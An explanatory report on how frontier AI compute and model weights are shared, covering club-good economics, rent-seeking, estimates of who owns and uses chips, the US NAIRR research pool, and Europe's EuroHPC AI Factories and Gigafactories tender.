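# Shared access to frontier AI compute and models: pooling, leasing and open release

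## Why compute and models are shared differently

Access to frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, depends on two assets, compute and model weights. Compute is the specialised chips, and time on them, that developers use to train and run models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored in a file that a computer can copy like any other. Few organisations can buy chips at frontier scale or train a frontier model alone. Since 2024, governments, universities and companies have tried to widen or control access by pooling chips, leasing out whole data centres, restricting who may buy or rent compute, and publishing weights for anyone to download.

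When one research group uses an hour of chip time, no other group can use that hour, so somebody has to decide who goes first. Model weights can be copied, so groups don't have to take turns with them. But somebody still has to pay to train the models, and people disagree about who should.

### Chips, weights and tokens

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells most of them, while Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Customers usually rent by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. Owners cannot save unused GPU-hours for later, so they watch their utilisation, the share of available chip time that does useful work.

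A model's weights are numbers set by training. The developer starts with random numbers, runs enormous quantities of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the text well. This takes thousands of chips weeks or months. Anyone who has the resulting file of weights can run the model or modify it with further training.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about the size of a short word, and the chips must work through the model's weights again for each new token. The second million tokens takes roughly as much chip time as the first, which is why companies price model use by the million tokens.

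### Rival and excludable goods

How far people can share a good depends on whether it is rival and whether it is excludable. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson described goods for which one person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). Economists now call such goods, for example a symphony, non-rival, and goods like a grain of rice rival. Richard Musgrave added the second property a few years later. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others away from it.

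In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer pointed out that rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both technology and law. He gives the example of a computer program, which is similar to model weights. The program's owner can exclude others through copyright, encryption or copy protection.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private goods: a GPU-hour; hosted model access when the servers are full | Club goods: weights that the developer keeps; hosted model access when the servers have room |
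| Non-excludable | Common-pool resources: a free demonstration server that nobody polices | Public goods: open weights |

Hosted model access, where customers send questions to a model on someone else's servers, appears twice in the table because its classification depends on how busy the servers are. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), James Buchanan set out to describe goods between the purely private and the purely public. Essential Scholars (2023) explain the theory with its usual example, a swimming pool. A few extra swimmers bother nobody, but past some number the pool becomes crowded, so most clubs limit their membership. A model provider with spare servers can likewise take on another customer without slowing anyone down. Once the servers are full, each new request delays the others or displaces one, and the provider has to ration access with prices, queues or usage limits.

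Buchanan also observed that well-off communities tend to have private swimming pools while middle- and low-income communities organise shared ones. Compute does not fit this pattern neatly, because two of the richest AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own hardly any of the chips they use.

Goods can move between the categories in the table. Radio broadcasts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, were once open to anyone with a receiver, but digital technology made them excludable. A developer decides which category its model weights fall into by guarding the file or publishing it for download, which is called an open-weight release. Reversing a release is much harder because, although a licence may forbid certain uses and a court may enforce it, the developer has no practical way to recover copies that strangers have already saved.

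Unlike model weights, compute can't be copied. Chip owners can give GPU-hours away or split one chip among several users, but each user still gets less than the whole. Someone who downloads an open model therefore pays nothing for the file but has to buy chips, rent GPU-hours or pay a hosting company by the token to use it. Most individuals can't afford the hardware for the largest models, so the practical value of a free download depends on what compute costs.

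### Who pays for training

Romer explained why a non-rival good is awkward to sell at cost. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory that makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and more workers, but it can reuse the design. If it also doubles the engineering time and this yields a 30-megabyte drive, the total storage it produces each year triples.

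Romer writes output as F(A, X), where A stands for non-rival inputs such as designs and X for rival inputs such as factories and labour. Doubling X alone doubles output, so paying each unit of X the value of what it adds to output uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing for A. A firm that sells at the cost of making one more unit can pay its workers and the interest on its capital, but it cannot recover what it spent on the design. Romer concluded that firms will invest in designs only if they can charge more than the cost of making one more unit, which requires some market power.

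An invented example puts figures on this. A model costs $500 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run, a sum that covers chips, electricity and an ordinary return for whoever owns the chips. Three groups want to use it over its lifetime:

- Large companies want 100 trillion tokens and will pay up to $10 per million.
- Small companies want 150 trillion and will pay up to $4.
- Students and academic researchers want 150 trillion and will pay up to $2.

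Each group buys all it wants if the price is within its limit, and otherwise buys nothing.

| Price per million tokens | Who buys | Income above running cost | Left after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Everyone | $0 | −$500 million |
| $2 | Everyone | $400 million | −$100 million |
| $3 | Large and small companies | $500 million | $0 |
| $10 | Large companies | $900 million | +$400 million |

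At a price of $1, everyone who values the tokens at more than they cost to produce gets them. Users then pay none of the $500 million training cost, so it has to be covered by investors, the developer's other business, a donor or taxpayers. If it comes from taxes, people who never use the model help pay for it.

At $3, users cover the cost of training, with $200 million coming from the large companies and $300 million from the small ones. But the students and researchers drop out, although they would have paid $2 for something that costs $1 to supply, so $150 million of benefit is lost. No single price avoids the problem in this example, because the most the students will pay is $2, and that price leaves training $100 million short.

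Charging different customers different prices could avoid it. At $4.50 for large companies and $1.50 for everyone else, the developer collects exactly $500 million above running cost and keeps all three groups. According to the 2021 retrospective *James Buchanan*, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Buchanan devised clubs partly to introduce such individualised prices for shared goods. This works only if the seller can tell the groups apart and stop the students from reselling to the large companies.

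If every group wanted twice as many tokens, a price of about $1.63 would cover training, and every group would still buy. A developer with many customers can therefore recover the same training cost at a lower price than a developer with few, which gives the larger company an advantage unrelated to the quality of its model.

If the developer publishes the weights, any company with chips can run the model, and competition pushes the price towards $1. The first row of the table then applies. Users gain, but the developer needs another reason or source of income to train the next model.

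### High prices and rent

Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep an asset in its present use. People often use the word as an accusation, but rents arise for various reasons, several of which can apply in the example.

Suppose the published weights again have many competing hosts, but there are only enough chips to produce 250 trillion tokens. At $1 people want 400 trillion. The price has to rise above $2 before the students stop buying and demand fits the supply, and it might settle at $3. The chip owners then collect $500 million in scarcity rent, which is income beyond what they needed to keep their chips running. They earn it without misleading anyone or lobbying for a favour. The higher price is useful because it directs tokens to the buyers who will pay most for them and gives companies a reason to build data centres. It can also be hard on people with small budgets, whose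 work may be worth far more than they can pay.

Monopoly rent comes from keeping competitors out. If one developer holds the weights and faces no close rival, its most profitable single price in the example is $10. At that price it makes $400 million after paying for training, but the small companies go without. Chips are available to serve them, unlike in a shortage, when all the chips are in use.

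The $3 price therefore has two possible explanations. It repays the developer for training and leaves no profit if the weights are closed, but if the weights are open and chips are scarce, the same $3 goes to chip owners and the developer gets nothing. Even the developer's $500 million is a rent by the strict definition, because once the weights exist, keeping them in service would be worthwhile at $1. Economists call such income a quasi-rent, since nobody would have made the investment without the prospect of it.

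Rent-seeking is spending effort to capture income through privilege or control, without creating matching value. Gordon Tullock's 1967 article *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* set out to explain why many studies had found that monopolies and tariffs did very little harm. When the monopoly developer in the example raises the price from $3 to $10, the large companies pay $700 million more. Standard analysis treats that as a transfer from buyers to seller, and counts as a loss only the $450 million of benefit that disappears when the small companies stop buying. Tullock argued that this leaves out the real resources people spend to win or resist such transfers. Richard Posner's *Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* made the same point about monopoly. The chance of monopoly profit draws people and money into obtaining monopolies, and society loses whatever else they could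 have done. In the example, the developer would rationally spend up to $400 million on lawyers and lobbyists to keep a competitor out.

Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) gave rent-seeking its name and described how it worked with import licences. Where officials handed out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built factories they did not need. Where officials used their own judgement, businesses spent money on trips to the capital or hired officials' relatives. Krueger showed that when businesses compete for licences in this way, an import quota costs a country more than a tariff that cuts imports by the same amount, because people leave productive work to seek licences.

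Krueger estimated the rents available in India in 1964 at 7.3% of national income, and those from import licences in Turkey in 1968 at about 15% of gross national product. Both estimates are rough. The Turkish one, for instance, extrapolates from a sample of about a tenth of imports and assumes that a 50% markup would have covered wholesalers' normal costs. Neither figure measures how much people spent competing for the rents. Krueger thought that spending was nearly impossible to observe.

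A high price in a shortage is therefore weak evidence of rent-seeking. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies the rapid growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, which increases demand, as the most likely cause of that year's tight supply and roughly 30% rise in GPU-hour prices. Evidence of rent-seeking would have to concern conduct, such as lobbying against new suppliers or signing contracts mainly to deny chips to a competitor. High prices and rent-seeking can still occur together, because companies that earn a large scarcity rent have good reason to want the scarcity to last. If a government allocated scarce chips in proportion to data centre floor space, Krueger's factories suggest that companies would build many data halls and leave them empty.

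### Access rights as a bundle

Asking who owns a shared asset is often too crude. Edella Schlager and Ostrom argued this about fisheries in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), where they separated five rights: access (entering the resource), withdrawal (taking something from it), management (setting the rules of use), exclusion (deciding who may enter) and alienation (selling or leasing the rights of management and exclusion). Different people can hold different rights, although in fisheries people usually hold them in four positions, each adding to the rights of the one before.

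Salmon and herring fishers in Alaska are authorised users. They hold fishing permits that they may sell, but a state commission decides how many permits exist, and the fishers do not make the rules. The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, are claimants because they decide among themselves where each crew sets its net but cannot keep newcomers away. A Turkish fishing cooperative that leases a lagoon from the government is a proprietor. It admits only people from three nearby villages and chases off intruders, but it cannot sell its position. Lobster fishers in Mexico's Ascension Bay are owners because they can sell their plots to one another.

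These roles have rough counterparts in AI. A person with an account at a model provider is an authorised user. A university department that receives a block of GPU-hours and divides it among its researchers resembles a claimant. A consortium that admits its own members and runs its own queue but cannot sell the machine resembles a proprietor. Google, with data centres full of its own chips, is an owner.

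For compute and models, five access rights cover the ground, each of them a question to put to any arrangement:

- Use: who may run jobs on the chips, or run the model?
- Allocation: who decides how much each user gets, and in what order?
- Exclusion: who can refuse entry?
- Transfer: may users pass their access to someone else?
- Revocation: who can take access back, and on what grounds?

The right of use combines Schlager and Ostrom's rights of access and withdrawal, which rarely separate in practice, though a researcher who has spent a grant of GPU-hours and can still log in has access without withdrawal. Transfer is wider than their right of alienation because it includes the resale of a user's own hours. They do not list revocation, and the closest thing among their cases is the Alaskan commission's power to buy back permits. Revocation matters more in AI because the assets differ so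 much in how easily they can be taken back. A provider can close an account on a hosted model within minutes. The owner of a data centre can normally reclaim it only when the lease allows, and a developer cannot reclaim downloaded weights at all.

Schlager and Ostrom also found that proprietors, like owners, often invest for the long term, because secure control over entry and use gives them enough reason to. A company that rents chips on a long, firm contract may plan much as an owner would, so not owning the chips need not put it in a weak position.

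### Who owns compute and who uses it

Ownership of AI compute is increasingly concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (the biggest cloud and data centre companies), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported in April that Google alone held about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing that they rent abroad.

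High fixed costs help to explain the pattern. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that these costs favour firms that can finance large projects internally or reserve scarce capacity years ahead, and that better models then bring in revenue for the next round of building. A combined share of 71% does not show whether the five large owners compete hard with one another or keep prices high, which is a question for competition law.

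Epoch AI uses chip makers' sales to estimate who bought the chips, since nobody has counted them one by one. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. Most of the rest goes into a category called "Other", which includes both businesses that buy their own chips and, as Epoch AI notes, the American national laboratories. The trend may also be less steady than it appears from the two percentages. Nvidia reported that customers outside the top five led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

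Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) adds up different chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on the peak number of 8-bit calculations each chip can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. Actual performance varies with the job.

Use looks different from ownership. Most hyperscalers rent out part of what they own, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory sit inside companies that own vast numbers of chips, but have to share them with cloud customers, advertising and other internal work. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave these estimates for the end of 2025:

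| Developer | Compute in use, in H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. In May, Epoch AI estimated the world's working total at around 16 million, assuming chips take one quarter to install after they are sold. That would give the five developers a little under 40%. If installation takes two quarters, the total drops to about 12 million and their share rises to about half. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's compute while owning almost none of it.

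The quality of the evidence varies by developer. OpenAI has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI converts power into chip counts, using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling each year. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025. The result was 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the main estimate.

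The figure for Anthropic is less certain because it rests mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the researchers had to judge how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier work, and they acknowledge that the division is unclear. The estimates exclude Chinese developers and end before SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, began renting chips to Anthropic and Google in 2026.

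One gap in Epoch's estimates has more to do with the definition of "use" than with missing data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's or OpenAI's models on their own cloud services for their own customers. Anthropic pays for that compute and books all the revenue, so Epoch counts the compute as Anthropic's. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent compute at Microsoft and booked only a fifth of the revenue, so Epoch leaves that compute out. This choice may shift the estimates by 10–25%. In either case, the developer may have the use of the chips without the right to move them from serving customers to research.

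## NAIRR, a public pool for American researchers

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States free access to compute, AI models and data. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, has run it since January 2024 with other agencies and more than 25 companies and non-profits. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own. Universities and national laboratories provide time on theirs, and companies donate cloud credits, chip time and access to their models.

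Most academics have little compute of their own. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) quotes one researcher's description of university compute: "We barely have enough to train the smallest models."

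### From a $2.6 billion plan to a $35 million centre

In 2020 Congress told NSF to set up a task force on a shared national resource for AI research. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources. Agencies would spend it in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart. They would retire each set of machines after six years, so researchers would always have some recent chips. A separate organisation would run the system day to day for $55–65 million a year.

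Congress has never provided money on that scale. The task force had also suggested a quicker pilot, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to launch one within 90 days. The pilot combined $30 million of federal funding with $80 million in private contributions, according to *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study of public compute for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The private contributions were largely in kind, and a company with spare servers can give away tokens at little cost. If the $80 million reflects list prices, the donors may have given up much less.

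The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but it continued. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended a permanent successor. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up a NAIRR Operations Center in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

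The $35 million pays for coordination, not chips. The new centre's duties include coordinating the organisations that supply resources, building a single web portal, training and helping users, and gradually taking over the pilot's work (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award comes to $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force expected coordination to cost. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, asked for a "lean" operation that might take on more work later if money is available.

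Chips still have to come from donors or other federal budgets, and NSF's own budget is small compared with the original plan. NSF (2026) reported that its cyberinfrastructure office, which funds all kinds of research computing, spent $249 million in fiscal 2025, excluding one large facility with its own account. The task force had wanted an average of $375 million a year, spread over several agencies, for NAIRR's resources alone.

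### How a research team gets compute

Suppliers first decide what to offer. In January 2026, the federally supported machines open to NAIRR users included 1,360 Nvidia H100-generation chips at five university computing centres, along with many older chips. Company offers included Microsoft cloud credits and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Voltage Park, a neocloud (a newer company that rents out AI chips), pledged one million H100 hours, enough to run about 114 chips continuously for a year.

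A research team then writes a proposal of up to three pages. Its members must work through an eligible US organisation, usually a university or non-profit, but they do not need to be US citizens to use most resources. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), at least two reviewers assess each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. They consider whether the project fits NAIRR's aims, the method is feasible, the team is ready to start and the project needs the compute.

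Proposals that pass go to a matching committee, which includes a representative of every supplier. The committee decides which machine or service the team will use, and it may cut the amount. The team hears within three months, then waits one to three weeks for access. It has at most 12 months to use the allocation, and any unused time then lapses. The deadline makes sense for GPU-hours, since a team that isn't ready may hold up one that is. In return for access, the team must publish its results openly and report on its progress.

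Teams that need less can ask for a start-up allocation on a single resource, which lasts up to three months and takes about two weeks to approve. University courses have a separate route.

### What an allocation can do

NSF lists awards individually and does not appear to publish an average size, but sample requests in the training material give some idea of scale. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) presents one request as excellent. The team planned 200 training runs, each needing about 500 hours on an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, and asked for 50,000 GPU-hours at Purdue University and 25,000 hours on Intel's AI chips in San Diego. Another team wanted about $16,000 of OpenAI credits to answer questions from visitors to a public data portal. A class of 150 students needed 3,000 GPU-hours for final projects.

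The 50,000 GPU-hours would take a researcher with four GPUs about 17 months of continuous running. A rough calculation shows what size of model they could train. Training takes about six calculations for each parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) and each token of training text. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the total number of calculations, C, about 120 × N², where N is the number of parameters. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion calculations a second at the precision usual in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 50,000 GPU-hours provide about 2.2 × 10²² calculations, enough to train a model of roughly 14 billion parameters if the team spends them all on one run and makes no mistakes. A run of 500 GPU-hours could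 train a model of about 1.4 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

Training a model from scratch also takes more of an award's computing hours than any other use. Testing an existing open model, or adapting it to medical images or a particular language, can take far fewer.

### Who benefits

Bruch reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, with at least one in every state. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and thousands of "innovators and students". Reaching every state is weak evidence of broad access, because an average of 18 teams and educators per state could all come from each state's best-known universities.

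Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive class, made up about 71% of users of NSF's national computing systems and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate NAIRR, which set out to include smaller institutions, so they may not describe its users. The application process could still favour people who already have compute. Michael and Middelkoop warn that proposals often fail because the team hasn't shown experience at a similar scale or connected its request to measured results. A researcher at a small college may have had no machine to make those measurements on, a problem the start-up awards are meant to solve.

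NSF does not appear to have published an overall refusal rate or how often the matching committee cuts requests. Antypas reported more than 150 requests after the first open call in 2024, and the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the first winners in May 2024. If all 35 came from that call, fewer than one request in four succeeded at first. Some of the others may have won time later, and the pool has changed a lot since.

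### The trouble with donated credits

Companies that donate to NAIRR also make products that academics ought to examine critically. For example, a team measuring how often OpenAI's models give dangerous medical advice might need credits from OpenAI. OpenAI has a seat on the committee that matches proposals to resources, so a researcher who hopes for more credits next year has a reason to soften criticism of the company. Donors may also gain commercially, because students who learn on one company's cloud often keep using it at work.

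Davies and Vipra describe a broader risk they call value capture, in which public investment in compute mainly benefits private companies. They worry that governments relying on companies for equipment and expertise lose control, and that public schemes can strengthen the firms that already dominate the market. They recommend that independent bodies with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies manage public compute under clear conflict-of-interest rules.

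NAIRR offers some protection. Outside reviewers judge a proposal before the matching committee sees it, and a team that asks only for government-funded resources can ask to stay hidden from the other partners. A researcher studying an open-weight model on a university supercomputer can therefore avoid the donors altogether, but one studying a closed model cannot, because its developer controls access. Without donated credits, that researcher would have to buy access from the same company, on its terms, with money that most academics don't have.

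The danger comes from the incentives. No case of a donor blocking or punishing a NAIRR project seems to be publicly known. NSF could reduce the danger by buying credits and distributing them without telling the company who receives them. But public money would then go to the large AI and cloud companies, which Davies and Vipra see as one of the main drawbacks of voucher schemes. Donated credits avoid that expense but leave researchers more dependent on the donors.

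### Too small for frontier work

In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, an article for the legal and policy site Lawfare, Nagar and Eaves (2025) argue that the United States should move beyond pilots and build public compute on a national scale. Universities produce knowledge that anyone can use, so they capture little of its value and can't bid against companies for chips. Nagar and Eaves put NAIRR's capacity at about 5,000 H100s, which they consider too little for the country's researchers.

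Even that figure was probably too high by the time they wrote. It matches a 2024 estimate in *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Summit, an old government supercomputer due to close that October, supplied 87.5% of the total, and the rest came to only about 600 H100-equivalents. Newer machines have since made up part of the loss, but scientists outside NAIRR use many of them too.

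CSET also added up the computing time actually allocated to AI projects. The total could have trained GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, about once, but not GPT-4. The gap with industry has since grown much larger. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, would have used up the million GPU hours Voltage Park donated in about 35 minutes.

However, frontier training is a demanding test for a scheme like this. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters of GPUs for development, and that even modest access can transform what a small organisation can do. Training one very large model would also have used up the whole pool, leaving nothing for hundreds of other teams.

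The task force wanted NAIRR both to support many users and to train models that need a lot of compute. Nagar and Eaves are right that NAIRR can't support frontier training, and full funding of the 2023 plan would not have changed that. The plan's budget averaged $375 million a year, little more than 2% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. It is harder to judge whether NAIRR is also too small for ordinary academic work without knowing how many good proposals it turns away.

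### NAIRR's legal position

NAIRR still has no dedicated law. In 2025, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish it permanently. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026. Obernolte told the committee that without shared resources, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

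By mid-September the full House had not voted on any of the AI bills that the committee had approved. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte thought Congress could combine them with other AI measures in time for a December vote. A bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Its supporters would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. That change would not necessarily hurt its chances, because the bill has sponsors from both parties.

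Four senators introduced their own version in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would give NSF a year to establish NAIRR and allow it to charge some users if it kept a free tier. People working for certain foreign governments could not use NAIRR. The bill contains no budget. It would require NSF to set up a process for accepting donations, but no company would have to donate or keep donating.

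Until a law passes, NAIRR depends on NSF's support, its annual budget and its donors' goodwill. Michael and Middelkoop listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause" in September 2025, and Dahan and colleagues still listed them that way in January 2026. If more donors leave, the federal machines will keep running. Teams that need only GPU-hours may be able to move to those machines, though they could face longer waits and have to adapt their software. A team studying a closed model would have no substitute if the model's developer withdrew.

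New donors can also appear, and National Compute, a private pool, has given credits to the US government. But NSF can't safely plan years of research around gifts. Under the task force's plan, federal agencies would have funded the suppliers directly. In Europe, the EU and national governments jointly pay for supercomputers that researchers can use.

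## How European governments jointly buy compute time

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers and shares out time on them. The European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members sit on its governing board, and national governments match the EU's spending. Through 19 AI Factories, EuroHPC JU gives companies and researchers time on public supercomputers. It is also preparing up to seven much larger AI Gigafactories, which private consortia would build and own. Governments would promise to buy part of the gigafactories' computing time.

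### The AI Factories

An AI Factory is a public supercomputer suited to AI work, with staff who help people use it. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the investment at €2.6 billion across 16 countries. The most powerful factory, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. In January, Axner (2026) listed ten others whose new machines had yet to arrive.

Companies apply through one of three routes, depending on how much time they need.

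| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours | Longest allocation | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms, start-ups and beginners | About 5,000 | 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast lane | Small firms and start-ups that know supercomputers | Up to 50,000 | 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large scale | Projects that can justify a large allocation | More than 50,000 | 1 year | 10 working days after a cut-off date |

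The two smaller routes work as queues. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), the only checks are whether the applicant is eligible and whether the project is technically suitable. Connic, a software company that checked the listed machines in September 2026, puts the Playground allocation at 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to keep two chips busy for the full three months. The limit of 50,000 hours in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* would occupy about 23 chips over the same period. One of NAIRR's model applications is for the same number of hours at Purdue University, but a NAIRR team may wait three months for a decision, and a European start-up could use up its whole allocation in not much more time than that.

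A queue favours whoever applies first, even if a better project arrives a week later. That seems a reasonable trade-off for speed when allocations are small, since a careful review could cost more than the computing time is worth. Large requests go through peer review, with two cut-off dates a month, according to the call text reproduced by Granted AI, a funding database.

These three routes are for industry, and a separate one serves scientists and public authorities. Applicants can come from the EU and many associated countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine, though this list, from EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, covers the older machines. Computing time awarded through EuroHPC JU's calls is free, but users must acknowledge the support in their publications and report on their results. Connic notes that the access policy also prohibits production use, so a start-up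 can train its chatbot on a public machine but has to rent chips elsewhere to serve its customers.

EuroHPC JU doesn't appear to have published overall figures on how many companies use the factories, how many it turns away or how heavily the chips are used. There is therefore better evidence that approval is fast than that the factories are widely used.

### The contract for the gigafactories

EuroHPC JU opened the call for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) put the cost of each one at €4–5 billion or more, and the consortium has to raise that money. The EU and national governments would be an anchor customer, a large and dependable buyer that signs up before construction. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reported that eighteen member states, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and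 Poland, have signed the joint purchasing agreement.

The tender has two lots, and each project has two phases. The table counts chips in H100-equivalents.

| | Lot 1: medium | Lot 2: large |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum chips, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Most the EU pays per project, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
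| Most the EU pays per project, phase 2 | €400 million | €800 million |
| Contract ceiling with national money | €1 billion | €2 billion |

If every project reached its ceiling, the EU would pay €5 billion and national governments another €5 billion. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) also predicts more than €20 billion of private investment. These totals are consistent with another rule, that the EU may pay no more than 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. To receive €5 billion from the EU, the consortia would have to buy about €29 billion of equipment. They would also have to pay for buildings and running costs, which don't count towards the limit.

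Only the first phase is firm, and the EU's share of it is €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) rightly compares the €1 billion with the headline figure of €30 billion.

At their minimum sizes, the seven sites together would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. The larger figure is about a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but the comparison is rough because EuroHPC JU and Epoch AI convert chips to H100-equivalents differently. The number of physical chips could be much smaller, since EuroHPC JU counts one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips as 7.26 H100s. A medium site could open with about 3,400 of them.

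Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, and EuroHPC JU later moved the deadline to 3 December. On 5 November it extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027, because some governments needed more time to pass their budgets (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December, and no list of bidders seems to be public yet.

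Winners will have up to 18 months to start operating and will then provide five years of service. At medium sites, public buyers will receive half of their time with managed tools for training and adapting models, and the other half as ready-made models and services for public offices and small firms. At large sites, the split is 60 to 40. EuroHPC JU explained before the call that each government decides who uses its share. Governments could also resell their time, according to the June information session.

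Governments have less control over when they get the chips. The consortium schedules public work alongside its commercial customers' work, and if a government needs a large block of chips at once, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide it. A country that wanted to train a large open model, which is the aim of a separate European competition, couldn't rely on this contract to supply enough chips at once.

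### Why a promise to buy helps to raise money

A data centre's owner pays for the chips before earning anything from them, and a bank can't be sure customers will come. A long contract with a government reduces that doubt.

Suppose a company plans to sell 10 million GPU-hours a year, which would keep about 1,140 chips running constantly. Electricity and staff cost €0.50 per GPU-hour. The market price is €2.50, but a cautious bank assumes it could fall to €1.50. At that price, the company would have €10 million a year for repayments, enough to support a five-year loan of about €42 million at 6% interest. If a government agrees to buy all the hours at €2.50 for five years, the company can count on €20 million a year for repayments, and the bank can lend about €84 million before the government has paid anything.

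The effect would be weaker at a real gigafactory, where the public buyers take only part of the capacity and the consortium must find customers for the rest. Under the purchase contract, the public buyers would start paying only after the site has passed a technical audit and begun service, so the consortium bears the risk that construction fails. Before the call, EuroHPC JU had also considered up-front grants, which would have exposed taxpayers to that risk.

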